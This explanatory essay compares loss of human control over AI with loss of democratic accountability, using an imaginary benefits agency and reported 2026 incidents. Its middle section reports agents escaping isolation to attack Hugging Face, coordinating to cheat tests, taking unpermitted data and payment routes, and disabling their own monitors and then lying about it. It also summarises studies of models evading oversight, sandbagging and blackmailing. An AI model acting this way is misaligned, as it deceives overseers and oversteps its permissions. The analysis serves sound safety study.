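# Whether AI's main risk to society is loss of human control or loss of democratic accountability

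## What do loss of control and loss of democratic accountability mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as reading a document, weighing evidence or planning a series of steps. People who study its dangers to society disagree about which is the gravest. Some fear loss of control, in which highly capable AI systems begin to act outside human command and people have no clear way to regain it. Others fear loss of democratic accountability. Software already helps decide who receives a benefit, a job interview, a police visit or a medical treatment, and they believe nobody answers to the public for the results.

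An imaginary benefits agency shows how much these two fears can differ. The agency handles 200,000 disability support claims a year. It has bought an AI system that reads each claim, compares it with tax and medical records, and gives a caseworker a score with a recommendation to pay, refuse or investigate. A human signs every letter, but this still counts as automated decision-making because the caseworker's decision depends on the score.

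Someone worried about accountability would start with a claimant the agency has refused. The letter gives her no reason she can check. The caseworker cannot reconstruct the score, the agency's lawyers treat the supplier's contract as confidential, and the minister tells parliament that the system works as designed. She has a formal right of appeal, but contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, also requires her to know what to dispute. If the system gets 2 percent of claims wrong, 4,000 people a year are in her position, and voters cannot find out.

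Someone worried about control would probably not be alarmed by the agency yet, because the system scores forms and the agency can switch it off. They would worry about later contracts, in which the agency replaces the scoring tool with an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision, and lets it open cases, move money and deal with other departments' agents. Such an agent might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It might then hide its errors from auditors or resist correction, and human oversight, meaning a person's ability to monitor, correct, override or stop a system, would exist in name only. People are most frightened by the same failure in a far more capable system, running a power grid or the computers on which other AI systems depend.

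### Loss of control

The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is a research agenda that came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The quoted phrase excludes temporary failures, such as a program that misbehaves overnight until an engineer stops it in the morning. The definition covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them.

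The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, defines loss of control slightly more strictly. AI systems must be operating outside *anyone's* control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The chapter on loss of control covers only the active route, and it distinguishes such scenarios from everyday cases in which a chatbot produces something its developer did not want. The report discusses over-reliance on AI for important decisions elsewhere, partly under human autonomy. It also notes that experts disagree widely. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

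*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) keeps the 2025 definition of loss of control almost word for word but adds two ways it could happen. A person might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, or AI might accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence bit by bit, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

How broadly one defines loss of control matters to the dispute. On a narrow reading, the benefits agency's scoring tool has nothing to do with it, but on the broad reading, a government that hands over one judgement after another until no official knows how to take them back has lost control, even though no machine has rebelled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, and complains that writers on the subject often don't define control.

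None of these definitions covers a small group of people who have perfect control of a powerful AI system and use it against everyone else. The system is still under human control, so the problem needs another name.

### Accountability, and what makes it democratic

Accountability is a vaguer word than control, and people often use it as general praise for good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens compares this popular usage to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposes a narrower definition. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition also works well for AI. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

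In the benefits example, the actor is the agency or its director, and the forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or an ombudsman. The agency first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions this account, and a director who knows only what is in the supplier's brochure will struggle to answer. Finally, the forum passes judgement. Bovens writes of "consequences" where others write of "sanctions", because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The forum does not have to impose consequences, but it must be possible that it will, or the agency is only providing information and is not answerable to the forum.

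The definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. Publishing source code makes an agency more transparent, which helps, but does not by itself make the agency answer to anyone in particular. Consulting disabled people before buying the system is participation rather than accountability, because accountability concerns past conduct. A model can generate an explanation of its own score, but the accountable actor has to be a person or an organisation because a model holds no office and has nothing at stake.

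Finding the right person to hold to account was difficult before AI. Bovens uses the "problem of many hands" to describe how so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or each individual in proportion to their part. In the example, the candidates include the official who set the cut-off score, the manager who signed the contract, the supplier, and perhaps a separate company that trained the underlying model.

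Accountability in this sense need not be democratic. A medical tribunal that disciplines a surgeon fits the definition, though voters have no part in it. For Bovens, the democratic element comes from a chain of delegation. Voters give power to representatives, who give much of it to ministers, who give it to civil servants and agencies. Each group answers to the one that gave it power, and representatives answer to voters at elections. His democratic test of an arrangement is whether it lets elected bodies monitor and evaluate what the executive does and get it to change course.

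Bovens points out that judicial review can look excellent as a check on power but doubtful as democracy, since judges may overrule what a majority wants. For disputes about AI, it is more useful to define democratic accountability somewhat more widely, as answering to the people a decision governs through officials, courts and elections. Courts matter here because a person whose claim is refused is more likely to reach a tribunal than to change the result of an election. The wider definition also covers private decisions. An employer that screens applicants with software does not get its power from voters, but it answers to them indirectly, through the laws their representatives pass and the regulators and judges who apply those laws.

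Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, and the dispute depends on this distinction. Control in the ordinary English sense means having power over something, and it includes orders, budgets and rules that a superior sets in advance. Accountability is one form of control among several. A director who answers to nobody and can adjust the scoring system or switch it off whenever she likes has complete control over the AI but is not accountable to the public. Conversely, Parliament might hold the minister to account by summoning him, rejecting his explanation and forcing him to resign, while the system keeps running because nobody knows how to stop it.

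### Harm to a person and harm to self-government

When an agency wrongly refuses a benefit claim, the claimant may lose her rent money or her health. The public suffers a different kind of harm when it can no longer find out how the agency decides claims, judge whether the method is acceptable, and change it. Either harm can occur without the other. If a caseworker makes a mistake and a tribunal corrects it, self-government still works. Conversely, an AI system could pay every claimant the right amount under a rule that no legislator can examine. No claimant would lose money, but citizens would have lost their say over part of the state.

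This matters for comparing the two risks because writers on both sides often set an individual harm against a collective one. Severe loss of control is a collective harm, and in the most extreme cases it is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A single refused claim will always look small beside that. It is fairer to compare severe loss of control with what happens to a society when the public can no longer hold anyone accountable for thousands of such decisions.

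It is uncertain whether individual harms add up in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the argument that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to oversee it in critical sectors, which could weaken institutional accountability over time. It also describes the idea that many small losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. The report calls both possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring such aggregate effects. That caution applies to the large-scale claim, not to the narrower point that a legislature cannot correct a rule hidden from it.

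### Three sources of opacity

Both fears draw on opacity, which exists when the people affected by a decision, or those who oversee it, cannot find out how a system or institution reached it. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity that writers had often treated as one.

One cause of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company protects a trade secret or an agency fears that fraudsters will learn to game the system, and either may also be hiding something embarrassing. Another cause is a lack of technical literacy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so a judge or a claimant could receive the complete program and still not understand it. The third cause is machine learning itself, in which software derives its own rules from large amounts of data. A model may combine thousands of features in proportions that produce accurate results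 but do not correspond to any reason a person would give. Even the engineers who built the system may be unable to explain a particular score.

The distinction matters in practice because each cause needs a different remedy. A court order or a disclosure law can overcome secrecy. Training, or an expert the claimant can afford, helps with a lack of technical literacy. These remedies do little when a model is too complex for even its makers to understand, and the options then are better methods of interpretation or a simpler model. An agency can have all three problems at once, and it may find it convenient to say a model is too complex to explain when its contract keeps the details secret.

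The technical cause is severe in today's general-purpose models. According to Bengio's group, these models contain billions or trillions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Existing techniques for looking inside the models depend on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Secrecy also persists, because developers usually restrict what they disclose about their training data, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons and sometimes, the group warns, in ways that can conceal bad practice. As a result, the claimant cannot contest her refusal, and an engineer worried about control cannot rule out that a model has a misaligned aim no one has noticed.

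### How the dispute formed

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, raised the fear of losing control of machines in the mid-twentieth century. The modern version of this fear owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) covers AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the difficulty of giving it goals acceptable to humans. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the book the outstanding modern classic on the subject but notes that it predates the present generation of AI.

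*The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, examined search engines, credit scoring and finance, where firms gathered detailed knowledge about individuals and used secrecy and the law to hide their own methods. Pasquale's argument applied even to fairly crude software, provided that its owners did not have to explain it.

For some years the two lines of work developed mostly separately, one called AI safety and the other AI ethics. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in November 2022 that he had until recently thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks the joke exaggerates, though less than he would like.

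The dispute became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports more than 30,000 signatories. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Prominent researchers and chief executives of leading AI companies signed it.

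Critics replied quickly, and many of them were working to reduce the harm that AI does. They included Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Deborah Raji. According to Bristow and colleagues, the common objection was that the March letter gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. In response to the May statement, the law professor Ryan Calo said that if AI did threaten humanity, it would be by speeding up existing trends such as inequality and the decay of reliable information. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

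Häggström looked for equal hostility in both directions but reports that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He says his own sympathies lie with AI safety, which is a reason for some caution about that finding. Bristow and colleagues record grievances on both sides, including complaints from ethics researchers that safety researchers had belittled their expertise and dismissed their concerns as pet issues.

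Dividing the debate into "ethics" and "safety" camps is a simplification, and the labels are misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and that a biased police tool is a safety matter for the person it targets. "Near-term" and "long-term" are no better, since discrimination will last a long time and many experts expect very capable AI soon. Bristow and colleagues do find a real disagreement, mainly about how likely AI is to escape control. They also find that the sides differ in their values, with one tending to count the interests of everyone, including future people, and the other tending to put the worst-off first. But both sides worry about competitive pressure and limited accountability in the industry, and they support many of the same policies. Many people belong to neither camp, including open-source developers,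 security professionals and those who want AI to advance faster.

Some people hold both concerns. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were stressing the continuities between the two fields as early as 2019. Häggström has tried to work in both, although he says that his contributions fall mostly on the safety side. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs, considers the prospect of machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he also says that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". His ranking depends on how likely and how bad he thinks each danger is.

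## How could people lose control of AI systems, and what has been seen so far?

The argument for fearing loss of control has five premises, all of which must hold. Researchers can test most of them against real systems. One rests more on logic than on observation, and the last describes something nobody has yet seen happen.

### The argument, step by step

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency replaces its scoring tool with an AI agent and tells it to clear the backlog of claims. The agent then has a goal, which does not require wishes or feelings, and its access to case files and payments lets it act on that goal. Whether AI systems can pursue goals in this sense is an empirical question, and few people still dispute that they can, since companies already sell agents that do this kind of work.

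Training may have left the agent misaligned. To train a modern agent, developers give a model a very large number of tasks, have a program score its attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They do not write its aims by hand, and the score only stands in for what they want. If a model copies the answer key and the scoring program doesn't detect it, training makes copying more likely. Yoshua Bengio thinks something like this lay behind a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026. "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway," he wrote in an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Training has sometimes been seen to go wrong in this way, but it is much less clear whether a habit of cheating on tests becomes a settled aim that an agent carries from one job to the next.

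The next premise is that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to keep its resources and avoid being stopped. An agent whose goal is to clear claims can't clear any once it is switched off, and it clears fewer if it loses access to the payments system. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. This reasoning about means and ends needs little evidence, but we need evidence to tell whether a particular system plans this way and whether training it to accept correction outweighs the incentive.

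OpenAI has reported failures in which models got round restrictions to finish a task. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets these as early forms of instrumental convergence. That may be right, but it goes slightly beyond the facts, because a model that ignores a rule to finish a task might still let someone switch it off. Staged experiments provide more direct evidence that models can resist human control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which several leading models tried to get round oversight and preserve themselves. It also cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail when its assigned goals clashed with its employer's plans. The experimenters designed these situations to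 give the models a motive, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is.

The agent's abilities must also exceed those of the people overseeing it, both in skill and in the volume of work it can do. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. As for volume, a team of reviewers cannot read everything that thousands of agents do in a day, so many developers rely on the written reasoning that models produce as they work. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says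 it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their goals in this way.

Finally, correction has to fail: the overseers notice that something is wrong and try to stop or retrain the agent, but can't. Copies might be running on machines the overseers don't control. The agent might have hidden the problem until it was too late. Or hospitals and payment offices might depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would do more damage than leaving it on. This premise is empirical too, and it has the least evidence behind it. None of the incidents reported in 2026 left people permanently unable to stop the agents involved.

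The probabilities of the five premises can be multiplied together only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. People who do this casually tend to treat the premises as independent, which can make the risk look reassuringly small. But a misaligned system that is better than its overseers at computer security, for example, is also better placed to defeat their attempts to correct it.

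### Systems that resist and people who stop supervising

The argument above concerns active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its supervisors. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising, and the system need not resist. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat both as failures of the same structure. They borrow a method from safety engineering, where analysts draw any organisation as a loop. A controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out, and a sensor reports back on the process the controller is trying to govern. People have lost control when the process leaves its safe limits, whichever part of the loop failed.

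In the benefits agency, the controller is a team of caseworkers, the process is the agent's handling of claims, the sensor is a monthly audit of 500 decisions, and the actuator is a button that suspends the agent. The audits go well for two years, so the agency cuts the sample to 50. The last employees who could process claims by hand retire. The button still works, but pressing it would halt payments to every claimant, and no manager will take responsibility for that. All of this happens without any resistance from the agent. If the agent had instead learned that it scores better when doubtful decisions stay out of the audit, and had begun to keep them out, the agency would face active loss of control, even with the same staff and button.

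Neglect and resistance call for different responses from the agency. Hiring auditors and rehearsing a return to manual work would address neglect, but auditors can do little if the agent falsifies what they see. Strict limits on the agent's access would help against resistance, but not if staff have forgotten how to assess a claim. The two problems are likely to occur together, because an agent that nobody watches has more opportunity to do something its operators never wanted.

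Loss of control can also be sudden or slow. Barrett and colleagues contrast a quick, obvious takeover with a gradual build-up of weaknesses that ends when some event makes the whole system collapse. Their method suits the slow kind better. They say that they do not address alignment, and that whether the method works for superintelligence is an open question.

### From hypothesis to incidents

As recently as January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* recorded broad agreement among experts that AI lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. That was a reasonable judgement of the systems of the time, which were chatbots and early agents that went off track after about an hour of work. The debate was mostly about what later systems might do.

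By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the existing rules dated from 2023, when many of the concerns in them were theoretical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic, its main rival, maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause.

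An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, did the most to change the argument. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

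METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack without payment from OpenAI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) relays its main findings. Some 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. One message board collected more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. The same article describes an agent that went astray during a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented human identities to win over a reviewer.

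OpenAI set up a public page for such cases after the Hugging Face attack. Forlini reports that by 16 October it listed 19, dating from January to 6 October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one that the company rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another, a model needed to pay for something to complete a task and used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models carried on even though their written reasoning raised the question of whether they had permission or were acting ethically.

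In these cases, the warning signs were in the models' own logs, in plain language, and nobody acted on them for weeks or months. An AI grader had even marked some of the hospital-data agent's responses as correct. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such work.

The nineteen cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI has not compared them with the total number of tasks its agents performed. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents from various developers clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. Its compilers went looking for bad behaviour, so the figure of 25 cannot be used as a rate either. Companies that disclose more also look worse than those that disclose less.

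OpenAI described two further cases on 20 October, in which agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing software turned off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier, unrelated instruction as permission. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed its monitor while moving a program. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". It has not determined whether the agents were overzealous or inclined to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*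 (2026). The company had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

Clearer instructions would probably stop an overzealous agent from removing its monitor, but an agent inclined to evade monitoring would try to get around them. OpenAI is developing tests to distinguish the two explanations. Until it has results, the agent's false denial is the most worrying detail, because over-persistence explains why an agent would remove its monitor more easily than it explains why the agent would lie about it.

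OpenAI twice stopped work because of these events, the first time for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It then introduced monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must halt the training run.

In its second pause, in late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. It announced the pause just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the agents had found access keys at the Department of Education but gathered only public data. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

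The company paused because its existing controls had not contained the models, and it alone decided when the new controls were good enough. One can also read the pauses as reassuring, because the company still had the power to stop and used it.

Whether any of these incidents counts as loss of control depends on the definition, and Barrett and colleagues quote two. The first *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and none of these incidents went that far. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last. The July incident seems to fit this second definition, because OpenAI was plainly not directing 700 of its agents reliably for several days.

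### Measuring the warning signs together

A single lie or unauthorised payment by an AI system is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues asked which combination of warning signs should worry people, and adapted three factors from criminology, which explains harmful conduct by a motive, an ability and a lack of restraint occurring together. A *misaligned motive* is the pursuit of objectives that differ from what people intend. A *harm-enabling capability* is the competence to act on those objectives. *Monitoring evasion* is the ability to carry on despite supervision.

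They divided these factors into 13 measurable aspects and tested them with 29 tasks, most of them from existing benchmarks. Motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI's interests over people's, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). Capability covers acting autonomously, attacking computer systems, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evasion covers awareness of being in a monitored setting, deliberate underperformance on tests, deception, persuasion and sabotage. Each factor receives a score, and the overall score is their product:

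loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the factors reflects the idea that all three have to be present. A highly capable model with no misaligned motive scores zero, as does a badly misaligned model that can't do anything. Multiplying also makes the overall scores small, since a model with 0.5 on every factor would score only 0.125.

The researchers ran the tasks on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Overall scores fell between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to enable loss of control. But no one has observed a real loss of control that could be used to set that threshold, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for establishing that any of them is safe.

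The test of whether the score predicted failures used 400 simulated cases, 20 in each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was short of memory could shut down another program to free some up. In another, it could trick a fellow AI agent into giving it access it lacked. A model failed a case only if it completed the harmful act and a second AI model, acting as monitor, missed it. Across the 13 models, the overall score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation was lower, at 0.57, for predicting which scenarios a given model would fail, so the score accounted for only about a third of that variation.

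The models were good at recognising that they were in a monitored setting, averaging 0.71, but much less inclined to act on this, averaging 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for deliberate underperformance. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed more often because it was more inclined to evade the monitor. This weakens the simplest argument for loss of control, that danger rises in step with ability. But the Qwen models showed between 18 and 33 percent more misaligned motive when they reasoned at length before answering, which also helps make models more useful.

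Huang and colleagues also used the framework to retrain one Qwen model on its weakest points, which lowered its failure rate from 32 to 25 percent with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate further, to 22 percent.

In at least one of the published simulations, the agent's standing instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of malicious software, and the simulation tested whether it would comply and conceal having done so. Such a scenario measures willingness to follow a bad instruction more than a motive that training has produced by accident. The monitor, GPT-4.1, was also an old and fairly weak model. The models in the study predate the summer of 2026, so their scores cannot be applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

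### Is "rogue" the right word?

News reports often say that these agents went "rogue". Techdirt calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides important issues. It suggests that the system turned on its makers, and it draws attention away from the people who built and ran it. OpenAI itself has reported that it lowered the safeguards before the July test, that models in training could reach the live internet, that a grader gave credit for misconduct, and that no one looked properly at the results for months. On this view, the software was faulty and the deployment careless, and saying that the AI rebelled understates the company's responsibility.

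A common reply is that a failure of control needs no malice. Barrett and colleagues observe that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard if the surrounding controls are inadequate. Researchers define loss of control by what the system is doing and whether people can direct or stop it, and none of their definitions requires ill will. In the step-by-step argument, things also go wrong through careless deployment, because developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake and overseers cannot keep up.

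The term "faulty software" also leaves out that a capable agent may look for ways around obstacles. An ordinary program stops or crashes when it is blocked. When the government website refused the request for hospital data, the agent looked for another way in and found one. An engineer fixing an ordinary bug can assume that the program won't search for a way around the fix, but that assumption is no longer safe with a capable agent.

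The critics have a stronger argument about blame. An agent cannot answer to a court or a parliament, and describing it as the culprit omits the organisation responsible. Their account also offers some hope, because companies know how to correct carelessness, while nobody yet has a reliable cure for misalignment. The events of October partly support each side. Less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its second pause, two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. But the company discovered and published these cases in under three weeks, compared with months earlier in the year.

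## How does automating a decision remove it from democratic accountability?

Democratic accountability can fail even when software does what its buyer ordered, because the people who placed the order may never have to answer for it. This differs from the 2026 incidents, in which the agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

Officials at a benefits agency get their power to decide claims through a chain of delegation that begins with voters, and they must account back up that chain for how they use it. Automation lengthens the chain near the bottom by putting a contractor and its model between the agency and the claimant.

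### Where the chain breaks

Parliament entitles people to support if illness stops them working, but it does not settle how many genuine claimants the imaginary benefits agency may wrongly refuse for each false claim it stops. Caseworkers used to decide this one file at a time, and not very consistently. With a scoring system, one cut-off score applies to every claim. If an official picks that score in a meeting with the supplier, a political choice becomes a technical setting that no member of parliament votes on.

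The agency also hands some of its discretion to the contractor. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) treats procurement as the moment when a government delegates public authority to the design of a system. If the contract rewards faster processing and lower fraud losses but doesn't mention wrongful refusals, the supplier has little reason to prevent them. Governments can outsource later steps too. Australia's Robodebt scheme combined automated data matching with private debt collectors (Moynihan, *Robodebt*).

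The contractor trains the model on past cases, and the model reproduces whatever patterns predicted the outcomes, so even the contractor does not directly choose the rule. If caseworkers ten years ago distrusted people who moved house often, frequent moves may now lower a claimant's score, though nobody at the agency or the contractor decided that they should.

A claimant who is refused writes to her member of parliament, who asks the minister, who asks the agency, which asks the supplier, which cites commercial confidentiality. Santoro observes that people complain to elected officials after the outcomes appear, but the decisive judgements were made when the system was designed. He calls checking outcomes without examining those judgements the "oversight fallacy". He imagines a city whose management software sends more police to districts with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record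 more incidents, so the software sends more patrols. Nothing has malfunctioned, and an official who reviews each day's patrol plan will find no obvious error. Because the city is invented, the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

Having so many contributors also worsens the problem of many hands, which Bovens described in large organisations long before they used AI. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that when an AI agent causes harm, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". No single person controlled every step, the system acted faster than anyone could intervene, and the law relies on a traceable sequence of human decisions. They also object to the word "autonomous" because, much like "rogue", it hides the people who set the system's permissions and decided to deploy it. They add that the European Union has withdrawn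 a proposed directive on AI liability, and that its plans delay meaningful enforcement of its AI Act until 2027 or 2028.

Even when many people contribute to an automated decision, someone can still be held responsible for it. A legislature could make the agency liable for every decision it issues, whoever wrote the software, much as employers are already liable for what their staff do. Claimants would then get the money they are owed, but liability would do less to correct the system, because a minister who accepts full responsibility still cannot fix a fault that nobody can find.

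### Three obstacles to an audit

Auditors, courts and regulators are responsible for locating the fault. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues use the term "unauditable authority" for one of seven threats, in which these bodies can't do that job. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea that a modern state's authority rests on public, intelligible rules, so that the people it coerces can inspect and challenge its reasons. They argue that AI creates three obstacles to this, and that institutions might manage any one of them but not all three together.

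One obstacle to accountability is that nobody can reliably verify a model's explanation of itself. A tribunal can put a caseworker under oath, cross-examine her and compare her answers with her notes. A language model can give reasons too, but they may not match the computation that produced its answer. AI companies face the same difficulty when they read their agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. In the benefits agency, a letter might cite a missing medical form when the decision depended mostly on the claimant's postcode.

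The volume of automated decisions also makes it harder to hold an agency accountable. A caseworker handles hundreds of decisions and an AI system can handle millions, but appeals and judicial review take cases one at a time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that even if the agency used a second AI system to check the first, a person would at some point have to understand and trust the checking system, so human attention would still be in short supply.

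Legal access is the remaining obstacle. A parliamentary committee can summon an official, but trade secrets, privacy law or a confidentiality clause may prevent the committee from inspecting a model's parameters and training data. Investigators may then be unable to examine the model even where tools for doing so exist. The same barriers protect private companies. A regulator who suspects that an employer's screening software discriminates has to reconstruct how it ranked applicants, and if nobody can do that, the employer is hard to prosecute.

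Human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may refuse a claim on a hunch and write down a respectable reason afterwards, and she may not know herself why she refused it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this, but answer that no human official combines all three obstacles, and that officials, unlike models, care about their reputations and fear punishment.

They are right about punishment, but their case about explanations is weaker. An auditor can run the same claim through a model twice, changing only the claimant's nationality, to see whether the score changes. The same test wouldn't work on a caseworker, who would remember the file. When an agency applies a single rule a million times, it also leaves a record that statisticians can study, and correcting the rule corrects it for every claimant at once. But a mistake in the rule also affects every claimant, and they can't reapply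 in the hope of getting a more sympathetic caseworker.

Only people whom the agency and its supplier allow to test the system have these advantages. Lack of legal access is therefore probably the most important of the three obstacles. It is also the easiest for governments to remove, because they sign the contracts.

### What a human in the loop has to do

Lawmakers usually respond to these worries by requiring a person to take part in the decision. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some emphasize that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input.

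Since 1995, the European Union has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, but the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an agency can escape the restriction by having a caseworker sign each letter. Giving officials discretion to disregard an algorithm also protects people less than it appears to. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a company's score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the defendant could not see how it was calculated. The court relied partly on the judges' freedom to disregard the score. Green argues that policies of human oversight all assume people can supervise algorithms well, that the evidence mostly suggests they can't, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems seem more legitimate.

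Suppose an agency uses a model to check 1,000,000 claimants for fraud, and 1 percent of them are committing it. The model catches 90 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Reviewers would then have 58,500 flagged claimants to check, of whom 49,500 had committed no fraud.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
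| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people the model flags, 9,000 are guilty, or 15.4 percent. The rest are honest, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones. The minister could still truthfully tell parliament that the model catches nine in ten fraudsters and classifies 95 percent of claimants correctly. A model that flagged nobody would classify 99 percent correctly, so a member of parliament who asks only about accuracy will learn almost nothing about how well the model identifies fraud.

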